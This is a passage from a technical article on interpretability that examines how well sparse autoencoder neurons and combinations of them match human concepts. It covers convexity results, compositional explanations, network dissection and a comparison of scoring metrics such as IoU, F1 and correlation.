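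For one cluster that a single straight boundary could separate from the rest, both kinds of SAE had a neuron with an F1 of 1. For another that required several boundaries, the best ReLU neuron reached 0.41, while a unit of four neurons reached 0.85. With Top-K, F1 rose from 0.46 for one neuron to 0.96 for three. By the theorem, a unit that scores 1 is possible for this cluster, so training fell somewhat short in both cases. The researchers trained every configuration from ten random starting points and reported the best result, so these figures are favourable. The starting point could change the scores substantially, but the general pattern stayed the same.

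Adding neurons to a unit sometimes lowered its F1 sharply. When the researchers added a fifth neuron to the four-neuron ReLU unit, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.09 because the new neuron did not fire on most of the cluster. The best five-neuron unit reached only 0.67.

Finding the best unit is hard because there are more than four billion ways to choose eight neurons from 64. Ranking neurons one at a time is much faster but can overlook a neuron that is useful only in combination with others, as B was. In one trial that ranked neurons by symmetric difference, the procedure passed over a neuron that had many false alarms but would have completed a good unit of three. It chose one with no false alarms instead, and the resulting intersection contained almost nothing of the target concept. On the smaller SAEs, however, ranking by F1 found units nearly as good as those from an exhaustive search, so poor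 search probably explains little of the shortfall.

The photographs came from Imagenette, which has ten classes, including chain saws and tench, a freshwater fish. The SAEs received activation vectors from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. An SVM trained to tell each class from the others reached an F1 of about 0.998 on its training images, so the classes came very close to meeting the one-neuron condition. The best combinations of SAE neurons reached an F1 of 0.897 with Top-K and 0.752 with ReLU.

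This comparison favours the SVM, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The SVM learned its boundary from the class labels, while the SAEs trained without the labels, which the researchers used only to choose among the trained neurons. A linear classifier can also separate a small sample by chance when the space has many dimensions. Still, the gap is wide, and it fits the explanation that boundaries that nearly separate the classes exist but training for reconstruction does little to make an SAE learn them. The artificial data also fit this explanation. On a second set with overlapping clusters, boundaries that the researchers built from the known shapes of the concepts had an error of 0.014, compared with 0.024 for the best trained ReLU units.

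Results for some classes were much better than the average. For tench, the easiest class for the SVM, a single Top-K neuron reached an F1 of 0.98. The units did worse on sentences from the review site Yelp, with a symmetric difference of about 0.17 on the observed data, compared with 0.041 for ReLU and 0.019 for Top-K on Imagenette. Even 0.041 is a large error for a class that makes up about a tenth of the images.

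Sparsity affected the number of neurons in the best unit more than width did. Across Imagenette and Yelp, the number of neurons active per input accounted for 38% to 83% of the variation in the best unit's size, and SAE width for 3% to 22%. In very sparse SAEs, F1 was usually highest with one neuron and fell as more were added. In denser SAEs, F1 tended to rise as the first few neurons were added, and often kept rising after that. A likely reason is that neurons in a sparse SAE each fire on few inputs, so requiring several to fire together quickly excludes instances of the concept. Neurons in a dense SAE fire on many inputs, so the same requirement removes false positives.

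SAE width affected match quality more on the artificial data. F1 improved as the SAEs grew from 4 to 32 neurons and then levelled off. A wider SAE has more candidate boundaries, but once a good combination is available, further neurons add little.

### Allowing OR and NOT

A unit fires where all its neurons fire, so it combines neurons only by AND. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes a method that explains a single neuron by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Mu and Andreas introduced the method in 2020 as an extension of network dissection. It searches for the formula, such as "(cat OR car) AND white", whose labelled image regions have the highest IoU with the regions where the neuron is active.

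Such a formula can describe a polysemantic neuron that separates no single concept. If a neuron fires on exactly the cats and the cars, it separates neither "cat" nor "car", but it does separate "cat OR car". It is less clear whether that counts as representing a concept. If a formula could be any length, one could list everything the neuron fires on and call the list an explanation. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the best possible IoU would then approach 1 for any neuron, and researchers usually allow only about three concepts per formula.

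Even within that limit, longer formulas have an advantage. The search keeps its best short formulas as it tries longer ones, so the top score cannot fall. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) describes a neuron that responds to sports grounds. Its IoU rose from 0.049 to 0.169 as its formula grew to ten concepts, including "bullring", "tennis court" and "NOT railing". Across four image classifiers, formulas of three concepts beat the best single concept on IoU for at least 99.8% of neurons.

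An alternative measure is the share of images containing the described concept in which the neuron's active region overlaps it. By this measure, the single concept scored higher than the longer formula for 54% to 56% of neurons in three of the networks and for 38% in the fourth, AlexNet. The measure removes the built-in reward for length, but it is a form of recall and does not penalize false alarms. A narrow concept that the neuron's active region always overlaps can therefore score higher than a broader formula that fits the whole activation set better. When Makinwa and colleagues used the measure to choose the formula, 438 of the 512 neurons in the last layer of ResNet-18 ended up with a single concept, and the scores tracked the classifier's accuracy less well than before.

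The number of possible formulas also makes the optimal one hard to find. By La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule, 1,198 concepts joined by three connectives give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Earlier work therefore used beam search, which extends only a handful of the best partial formulas at each step and can discard one that would have led to the optimal formula. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could reach and discards only those that cannot lead to the optimal formula, so it is guaranteed to find it. On a dataset with overlapping labels, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161.

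The optimal algorithm's formulas fit only slightly better than beam search's. For the neurons on which the two methods disagreed, average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Even the best available formulas for these neurons were far from separation, at least with the high threshold these studies use, which counts only the strongest 0.5% of activations. In most disagreements (73% to 93%, depending on the network), the two formulas differed in both their concepts and their IoU. In a smaller group, they had the same concepts and the same IoU but joined the concepts differently. In one such case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room)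 OR ball pit", which picks out the same regions without implying a restriction that can't be tested on this dataset.

Allowing OR on the neurons' side would make separation too easy. The impossible case of {1, 4} against {2, 3} would need only two ReLU neurons if either could fire, one for inputs below 1.5 and one for inputs above 3.5. More generally, a single point is its own convex hull, so a unit can isolate each instance in a finite collection with no duplicate vectors. Joining those units with OR would separate any set of inputs, even one chosen at random. With only AND, a set of ReLU neurons can fail to separate a concept because of the geometry of the data, so a success is informative.

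## Approximation, or matching a concept beyond the observed data

A unit that separates a concept makes no errors on the data, but it may also fire across large regions that contain no data. For example, the neuron that separates {1, 2} from {4} has the total 6 − 2x, so it also fires at −5 and −1,000,000. A ReLU neuron fires on an unbounded half-space, whereas a finite collection of photographs occupies a bounded part of the activation space. Separation doesn't constrain the unit's behavior outside that part. This behavior matters if the network later receives inputs unlike those in X, or if someone wants the unit to stay silent on unfamiliar inputs.

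Approximation compares the two sets over the whole activation space. Let θ̃ be the set of all points in that space on which the unit fires, so that θ is the part of θ̃ inside X. The unit ε-approximates the concept C if

ν(C △ θ̃) ≤ ε.

The probability on the left is the approximation error, e_app. The corresponding error on the data, μ(C △ θ), is the separation error, e_sep. Suppose ν is uniform between 0 and 10 and the concept covers 1 to 2 inclusive. The neuron above fires from 0 up to 3, so its approximation error is 0.2. Two neurons with totals x − 1 and 2 − x form a unit with zero error, because they miss only the endpoints, which have probability zero.

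### Which concepts ReLU units can approximate

Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU units can approximate a concept C arbitrarily closely exactly when C is convex up to a set of ν-probability zero, meaning that some convex set K satisfies ν(C △ K) = 0. A unit can separate a concept that fails this condition. For example, if the instances form a ring with nothing in the middle, a unit can separate them from non-instances outside the ring because the hole contains no data to misclassify. But if ν gives the hole a positive probability, firing there counts as an approximation error.

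To see why convexity is enough, suppose C agrees with a convex set K. Choose a closed and bounded set inside K that leaves out less than ε/2 of the probability, and let Q be its convex hull, which also lies inside K. By the construction used for separation, finitely many neurons can fire on all of Q and exclude every point that is more than a small distance from it. Shrinking that distance may take more neurons, but it tightens the unit around Q until the probability of firing outside Q is below ε/2. The total error is then below ε. (If K itself has probability zero, two neurons that never fire together are enough.)

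For the other direction, suppose units can approximate C arbitrarily well, and take a sequence of them with errors below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The errors from the qth unit onwards add up to less than 2^(1−q), which shrinks to zero as q grows. So, outside a set of probability zero, only finitely many units misclassify each point. Let K be the set of points that belong to all but finitely many of the units' activation sets. K agrees with C outside that probability-zero set. K is also convex, because if two points belong to every activation set from some unit onwards, so does the segment between them.

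A nonconvex concept has an irreducible error, the lowest value that ν(C △ K) can approach over all convex sets K:

e_irr = inf ν(C △ K).

No ReLU unit has a smaller error than the best convex set, and some units come as close to that error as desired. The best convex set need not be the concept's convex hull. Let ν again be uniform between 0 and 10, and let the concept cover 0 to 1 and 4 to 10. The hull includes the gap from 1 to 4, so its error is 0.3. The interval from 4 to 10 misses the part of the concept from 0 to 1, but its error is only 0.1, and no interval has a smaller error. Top-K units can have nonconvex activation sets, so this limit on the error does not apply to them.

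### How many neurons a close fit needs

The theorem allows any finite number of neurons. Zhang and colleagues also bound the error for a unit of at most m neurons, under stronger assumptions. The concept must lie in a flat subspace of r dimensions, with r at least 2, and ν must put all its probability on that subspace, with a continuous density that is positive everywhere. K must be closed, bounded and convex, with a nonempty interior within the subspace and a smooth boundary that curves outward at every point. For all sufficiently large m, some unit then satisfies

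e_app ≤ ν(C △ K) + A · m^(−2/(r−1)),

where A depends on K, ν and r but not on m. The first term is the error of replacing C with K, and it disappears if C and K agree. The second is the cost of imitating a curved boundary with flat ones.

The exponent comes from how far the corners between flat faces stick out from a ball. If m faces touch the ball at evenly spread points, the angle between neighbouring points is roughly proportional to m^(−1/(r−1)). The corners stick out roughly in proportion to the square of that angle, which gives m^(−2/(r−1)). A regular octagon drawn around a circle of radius 1 has 0.172 more area than the circle, and a regular 16-sided polygon has 0.041 more. Doubling the number of sides cuts the excess to about a quarter, as the formula predicts for r = 2.

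In three dimensions the exponent is −1, so doubling the number of neurons halves the shrinking term. In 11 dimensions it is −1/5, so halving the term takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many neurons. In r dimensions the factor is 2^((r−1)/2). For a concept that filled all 768 dimensions of the DINOv3 vectors, it would be about 10¹¹⁵. Concepts may occupy far fewer dimensions, and the formula is only an upper bound. For example, six neurons match a cube in three dimensions exactly, except at its boundary, even though a cube doesn't meet the smoothness condition.

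Zhang and colleagues checked the rate on artificial concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. When they built units directly from up to 1,024 evenly spread boundaries, the errors fell at about the predicted rate or faster. The errors of trained SAEs also fell quickly at first, then levelled off. In higher dimensions, both kinds of unit improved more slowly and ended with larger errors.

### Choosing ν

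Zhang and colleagues present detection, separation and approximation as increasingly strong criteria, but approximation does not always imply separation. A positive ε allows errors that separation does not. Even when ε = 0, the implication holds only if ν gives positive probability to every set that has positive probability under μ. Otherwise, a unit can satisfy approximation while making errors on data that has zero probability under ν.

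In an extreme case, the data are a finite sample and ν is spread continuously over the activation space. Each photograph is a single point, so the set of dogs has ν-probability zero. A unit that never fires then has an approximation error of zero, although it misses every dog.

One repair that Zhang and colleagues suggest is to mix the data with a second distribution π that covers the blank regions:

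ν = αμ + (1 − α)π, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Every set's probability under ν is then at least α times its probability under μ, so e_sep ≤ e_app/α. With α = 0.5, an approximation error of 0.01 guarantees a separation error of at most 0.02. With α = 0.05, the same approximation error guarantees only that the separation error is at most 0.2. That bound is useless if dogs make up a tenth of the data, because even a unit that never fires has a separation error of only 0.1.

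The mixture doesn't specify what the concept contains outside the data. Zhang and colleagues define C as a subset of the observed data X, so every point outside X counts as a non-instance. Taken literally, this definition makes it a false alarm when a unit fires on a new photograph of a dog. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts in language models, instead requires that a region found from some instances of "animals" also contain animals left out of the search. Meeting that standard requires extending C beyond the sample and deciding which activation vectors would count as dogs, perhaps including vectors that no photograph produces. For their artificial clusters, Zhang and colleagues count points within a cutoff distance of a cluster as part of the observed data. It is much less clear where to put such a cutoff for dogs.

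The researcher also chooses π, ideally based on the inputs that the detector is likely to receive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. For a network trained on photographs, drawings of dogs are an example of covariate shift, and a dog neuron should fire on them. It should not fire on animals from categories absent in training, which are an example of semantic shift. If π contains only these unfamiliar animals, a low error is no evidence that the neuron recognises drawings of dogs.

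### Tests with unseen inputs and a held-out concept

Zhang and colleagues tested how trained SAEs behave beyond the observed data by adding artificial unseen points, which made up 0%, 20% or 80% of the total. In the artificial dataset with overlapping clusters, these points came from the gaps between concepts. Combining several neurons again improved the match. For a concept that overlapped one other, the best ReLU neuron had an F1 of 0.71, while a unit of four neurons reached 0.93. For a concept that overlapped three others, F1 rose from 0.28 with one neuron to 0.63 with five.

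The average errors show how much the choice of ν can affect a result:

| Share of unseen points | Boundaries built from the known shapes | Best trained ReLU units | Trained units, seen points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0142 | 0.0235 | 0.0235 |
| 20% | 0.0122 | 0.0240 | 0.0274 |
| 80% | 0.0033 | 0.0089 | 0.0429 |

With 80% unseen points, the trained units' overall error is much lower than before, but their error on the observed points has nearly doubled. The overall error fell because the unseen points were easy to exclude and dominated the average. The observed points contribute about 0.0086 (0.2 × 0.0429) to the overall error, which is almost all of it.

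When unseen points made up 20% of the total, the selected units fired on 1.05% of them for the artificial data, 2.2% for the Imagenette photographs and 0.6% for the Yelp sentences. For the photographs and sentences, Zhang and colleagues generated the unseen points as vectors in random directions, matched them to the real data in length and in angle to the average vector, and kept only those outside the convex hull of the data. They acknowledge that such points may be easier to exclude than realistic inputs close to a concept, so the low rates are weaker evidence than they appear. Even so, giving unseen points more weight raised the error on the observed photographs from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K. On Yelp, the error rose only from 0.170 to 0.178.

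In a separate experiment with a real concept, the researchers removed tench from the SAEs' training data, then brought its photographs back when choosing neurons. The best combination of Top-K neurons reached an F1 of 0.80, down from 0.98 for a single neuron when tench was in the training data. For ReLU, the best F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Neurons that the SAE had learned from nine other classes, such as chain saws, therefore picked out most tench photographs with few false alarms. The approximation error for the other nine classes changed by no more than 0.012.

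This was a favourable test, because tench was already the easiest class to separate and the researchers used labelled tench photographs to find the right combination. They withheld the class from the SAE but not from DINOv3. The result is evidence that a unit can detect much of a concept that has no neuron of its own, but not that a unit chosen for one concept will keep its boundary in the right place when the inputs change.

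### Are concepts convex in trained networks?

The approximation theorem makes convexity an empirical matter. The idea that concepts are convex comes from cognitive science, where Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human categories form convex regions in a space of perceived qualities. *Spaces in the Brain* cites colours, tastes and vowels as examples. If red is convex, a learner who knows two shades of red can safely treat the shades between them as red.

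*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) measures the convexity of class regions in networks for images, speech, text, body movement and blood-cell images. The researchers took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activation vectors, and passed them through the remaining layers. The convexity score is the share of points that the network still assigned to the class. A second score uses paths between neighbouring data points, which allows for curved regions. Both scores were well above those for random labels in every domain, and further training on the class labels generally raised them.

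This method uses the network's own classifications to label points in blank regions, so no person has to say what they depict. It therefore measures the convexity of the set of points the network classifies as dogs, which can differ from the set of actual dogs. In the last layer, this set is always convex, because the classifier assigns each input to the class with the highest linear score, which makes every class an intersection of half-spaces. The scores for earlier layers are more informative, but a high average along line segments still does not give the irreducible error, which depends on ν and on the best convex set.

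Tětková and colleagues also found that classes with more convex regions before the extra training had higher recall after it. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a university announcement of the journal version, presents this as a general rule that more convex regions lead to better learning. But the correlations in the 2023 version were 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for only about 5% or 6% of the variation in recall. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also reports a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behavioural data in image models.

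Other evidence concerns properties weaker than convexity. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with 50 prompts for each of ten concepts, such as "horse" and "truck", changing only the concept word between concepts. The activations for each concept formed a local cluster, but a cluster can be crescent-shaped, and the paper does not claim convexity. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), a classifier with curved boundaries often stayed accurate where a linear one failed. This does not show that the concepts were nonconvex, because a linear classifier also fails on a convex concept surrounded by non-instances.

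Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that the image model DINOv2 builds each activation vector by adding weighted averages of a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. Concepts would then be convex regions around those examples. They present this as a hypothesis, with some signs in the data to support it. Their SAE also contains "Elsewhere" neurons, which fire everywhere in an image except on a particular object. Single neurons capture these concepts, even though a concept defined by exclusion could easily be nonconvex. Either the object's vectors lie to one side of the others, or competition between neurons excludes them, because the SAE uses a form of Top-K.

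Whether a concept is convex can also change from layer to layer. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) considers two classes shaped like interlocked rings. Each ring passes through the other, so the convex hull of each contains points from the other, and no ReLU unit can separate them. A network with a linear final layer must unlink the rings before that layer, and a narrow ReLU network can do this only by folding the space. A concept that is impossible to approximate in an early layer may therefore be easy to approximate in a later one.

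### Detectors under distribution shift

Convexity would make a good unit possible, but the unit or probe a researcher finds may still fail on new kinds of input. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on eight text datasets, with changes such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built on SAE neurons often generalised worse than logistic regression on the original activation vectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied neurons and probes that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that their performance varied widely across new datasets. A few SAE neurons matched the linear probe on one dataset, and some worked where the probe failed, so neither detector was consistently better.

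When a probe fails on a new kind of data, the network may still contain the information the probe was meant to find. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on six image models to tell an object from its background. On artificial images made of two textured or coloured regions, probes trained on natural photographs had accuracies of 0.68 to 0.73, while probes trained on the artificial images reached 0.92 to 0.98. The activation vectors contained the information needed to separate object from background, but the boundary learned from photographs was in the wrong place for the artificial images.

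New combinations of familiar concepts can also cause failures. In a small example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An SAE failed to recover the missing combination even when given the correct answers in training. Sparse coding, which searches for the active concepts afresh for each input instead of using a fixed encoder, succeeded, so the concepts in this example were recoverable and the fixed encoder had failed to generalise.

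## Scores for a partial match

Trained neurons almost never meet an exact criterion on real data, so researchers score how well a neuron matches a concept and call it a detector if the score passes a cutoff. The same neuron can pass or fail depending on which score and cutoff they choose.

### Network dissection

For image classifiers, the practice goes back to Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The method then treats each filter as follows:

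1. Record the filter's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge the filter's coarse grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compute the IoU of the marked pixels and the concept's labelled pixels across the whole dataset.
4. Give the filter the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

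A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its filters match. ResNet scored higher than VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained to recognise scenes scored higher than those trained to recognise objects.

To check the labels, the researchers used a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. People could give a valid description of 194 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks these down into 114 filters for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and eight for materials. Raters accepted 71% of network dissection's labels for these filters, compared with 91% of the descriptions people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, because Broden has few good names for the simple patterns there.

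*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later raised the share of activations that count as firing to 1% and used a segmentation model to label the pixels. The 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours.

These matches could have arisen by chance because there were many concepts to choose from. To test this, the 2017 researchers rotated AlexNet's activation space at random, so that each new "neuron" was a random mixture of the 256 original filters. A rotation loses no information, but the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the network's later layers on the rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The original filters therefore align with human concepts much better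 than arbitrary directions do, although the network doesn't need this alignment to classify scenes.

The result seems to conflict with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons, but the two studies used different measures as well as different models. Some random mixtures in AlexNet, such as one for heads, also had consistent top examples, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed that they were a worse match.

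### What an IoU of 0.04 means

The 0.5% threshold limits how high IoU can go. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the filter fires on 0.5%, their intersection is at most 0.5% and their union is at least 5%. IoU therefore cannot exceed

0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1,

even if the filter has no false alarms. (The exact limit varies, because the method sets the threshold on all images but computes each IoU only on images with labels of the relevant type.)

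The threshold also changes what the cutoff requires. If the concept covers a share c of the pixels and the overlap is t, then IoU is t/(0.005 + c − t). Setting this to 0.04 gives t = 0.04(0.005 + c)/1.04, from which precision and recall follow:

| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision at IoU = 0.04 | Recall at IoU = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
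| 5% | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 12% | 0.042 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a filter can reach the cutoff even if 92% of the pixels it fires on lie outside the concept. For a concept that covers 12%, almost all of the pixels it fires on must lie inside the concept, and no filter can pass if the concept covers more than 12.5%. In every row, precision is still at least eight times that of a randomly placed mask.

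The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the cutoff "surprisingly low". He points out that even the best filters shown in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 0.3, that only a small fraction of ResNet's filters pass 0.04, and that up to 37 of them match the single concept "airplane". He concludes that the evidence for concepts in single neurons is weak. (He also requires that removing the neuron impair the network's use of the concept, which no overlap score can show.)

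The low scores are partly a product of the threshold, which makes an IoU of 0.3 impossible for any concept that covers more than about 1.7% of the pixels. But this doesn't justify the cutoff of 0.04 for small concepts, where it allows mostly false alarms. Bau and colleagues defended the cutoff in 2017 on the grounds that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good reason to use the cutoff for comparing networks, but it does not show that any particular filter represents its concept.

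In the 2020 study, one filter in a VGG-16 network trained without airplane labels had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. Yet its peak activation distinguished airplane photographs from other photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-instances on which the filter does not activate. A filter's activation can therefore be a good sign that a picture contains an airplane even when the filter marks the wrong pixels.

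However, only two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the true positive and true negative rates were both 85.6% and the classes were equally large, every 1,000 photographs would produce about 1.7 hits and 144 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.02. The actual split between the two rates may give a higher F1, but a high balanced accuracy does not guarantee a good match. Gale and colleagues tested a few filters in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that network dissection had labelled as object detectors, and found that they had low recall and many false alarms when used to classify whole images.

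### How the scores treat rare concepts

Accuracy, F1 and IoU compare two sets. Three other common scores can use the activations directly, without a threshold:

- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random instance of the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random non-instance, with ties counting as half.
- Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on instances minus its average on non-instances.
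- Correlation measures how closely activations and concept labels rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a dog, and three neurons each output 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise. One neuron never fires. A broad neuron fires on all 10 dog photographs and 50 others. A selective neuron fires on eight dog photographs and two others.

| Score | Never fires | Broad | Selective |
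|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mean activation difference | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Correlation | Undefined | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| IoU | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The neuron that never fires has an accuracy of 99% because it correctly classifies the 990 photographs without a dog. Its accuracy is higher than that of the broad neuron, which fires for every dog. AUC and mean activation difference rank the broad neuron above the one that never fires, but also above the selective one. The broad neuron's 50 false alarms outnumber its hits five to one, but they barely affect either score because they are only 5% of the photographs without a dog. F1 and IoU exclude photographs that neither show a dog nor activate the neuron, so adding easy negatives can't raise them.

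A score based on mean activations can also be high when a neuron misses most examples of the concept. Gale and colleagues examined a variant that divides the difference between the two means by their sum, and found that it greatly overstated how selective neurons were. A neuron that fires on one dog in ten and on nothing else gets the maximum score of 1, because its mean activation on non-dogs is zero.

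*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates descriptions of neurons in vision models by generating images from each description and comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. It reports the AUC and the difference in mean activation, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs. For output neurons of ResNet18, whose classes are known, correct descriptions had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average difference of 6.46, while random descriptions scored 0.47 and −0.11. Both scores can therefore be used to reject an unrelated description, but one that is slightly too narrow or too broad is harder to detect.

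### Two tests for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for exactly this weakness. They start from the six-picture example, where the neuron fires on exactly the pets. With the neuron as the detector, which swaps the paper's "recall" and "precision", the four candidate labels score as follows:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
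| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than every other label.

Two tests generalize the example. The missing-labels test removes the concept label from a random half of its instances, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until the concept has doubled in size, which makes it too broad. If the original concept was a good description of the neuron, its score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if, in both tests, it falls for more than 90% of real neurons and more than 90% of simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings in vision and language and included hidden neurons, output neurons and linear probes.

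In a separate evaluation, the researchers used neurons whose function they already knew, mostly output neurons that each stand for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how reliably the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones. A result of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 0. The table gives the main results, again with the neuron as the detector.

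| Score | Missing labels: neurons whose score fell | Extra labels: neurons whose score fell | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Recall (their "precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC (their "inverse AUC") | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
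| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Precision (their "recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. Two others were borderline. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve when the concept is used to predict the neuron's firing, scored 0.84 on the known neurons.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron matches its concept perfectly and fires on a share p of the inputs. If half of the concept's labels are removed, half of the neuron's firings become false alarms. IoU falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, however small p is, but accuracy falls only by p/2. For a neuron that fires on one input in 1,000, that drop is 0.0005, which is too small for the test to count. AUC falls by even less, about p/4. This problem especially affects SAEs, because their neurons are trained to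 fire rarely.

Precision fails for a different reason, since marking more inputs as showing the concept can never reduce the share of a neuron's firings that show it. Precision remains popular partly because it needs labels only for the inputs on which the neuron fires, whereas IoU and correlation also need labels for the others. Correlation can be computed with fewer labels on a sample made up half of top activations and half of random inputs, but this version failed the extra-labels test because the score fell for only 60.3% of neurons. OpenAI used samples of this kind to score GPT-4's explanations.

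Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, so passing them does not make a score reliable. Cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can change it substantially. Correlation subtracts the average first, so the constant has no effect. The results on known neurons may not hold for hidden neurons, which could behave differently from output neurons. This concern applies less to the two label tests, which included hidden neurons. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave nearly the same results.

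### Graded activations and yes-or-no concepts

Correlation did better than F1 and IoU on the known neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is probably because a threshold discards useful information and no single threshold suits every neuron. The choice of threshold can also change which concept a neuron matches. Suppose a neuron's activations are between 6 and 10 on dogs, between 3 and 5 on wolves, and below 2 on everything else. The neuron matches "dog" with a threshold of 5.5 and "dog or wolf" with a threshold of 2.5.

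Using the same percentile threshold for every neuron makes all activation sets the same size, however common or rare the concepts are. If a fifth of the inputs show dogs, a neuron that counts as firing on only 0.5% of the inputs has a recall of at most 0.025 for dogs. Lowering the threshold raises the maximum recall but usually adds false alarms.

A graded neuron can match a yes-or-no concept perfectly. In a finite collection of inputs, a threshold can separate instances of the concept from non-instances whenever the neuron's lowest activation on an instance is higher than its highest activation on a non-instance. AUC equals 1 under the same condition. Gale and colleagues call a neuron that meets this condition "localist". Earlier researchers had found localist neurons for letters and words in small recurrent networks, but Gale and colleagues found nothing close to them in AlexNet.

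Correlation can be well below 1 even for a localist neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations on four photographs are 10, 2, 1 and 0, and only the first two show dogs. A threshold of 1.5 separates the dogs, but the correlation with the labels is only 0.69, because the neuron responds so differently to the two dogs. This is a fault in correlation as a score if the claim is that the neuron signals whether a dog is present. But the concept may be graded too. If 100%, 20%, 10% and 0% of people see a dog in the four photographs, the neuron's correlation with those percentages is exactly 1, and a threshold would discard the differences in activation that produce this match.

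### Tolerance for missing parts

All of these scores tolerate errors on some share of the inputs, regardless of which inputs they are. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, instead allow for incomplete instances. In their model, a concept consists of k parts, each of which may have k parts of its own, down to basic parts that are either present or absent. A concept has support at level r if at least rk of its parts are either basic parts that are present or larger parts that themselves have support at level r.

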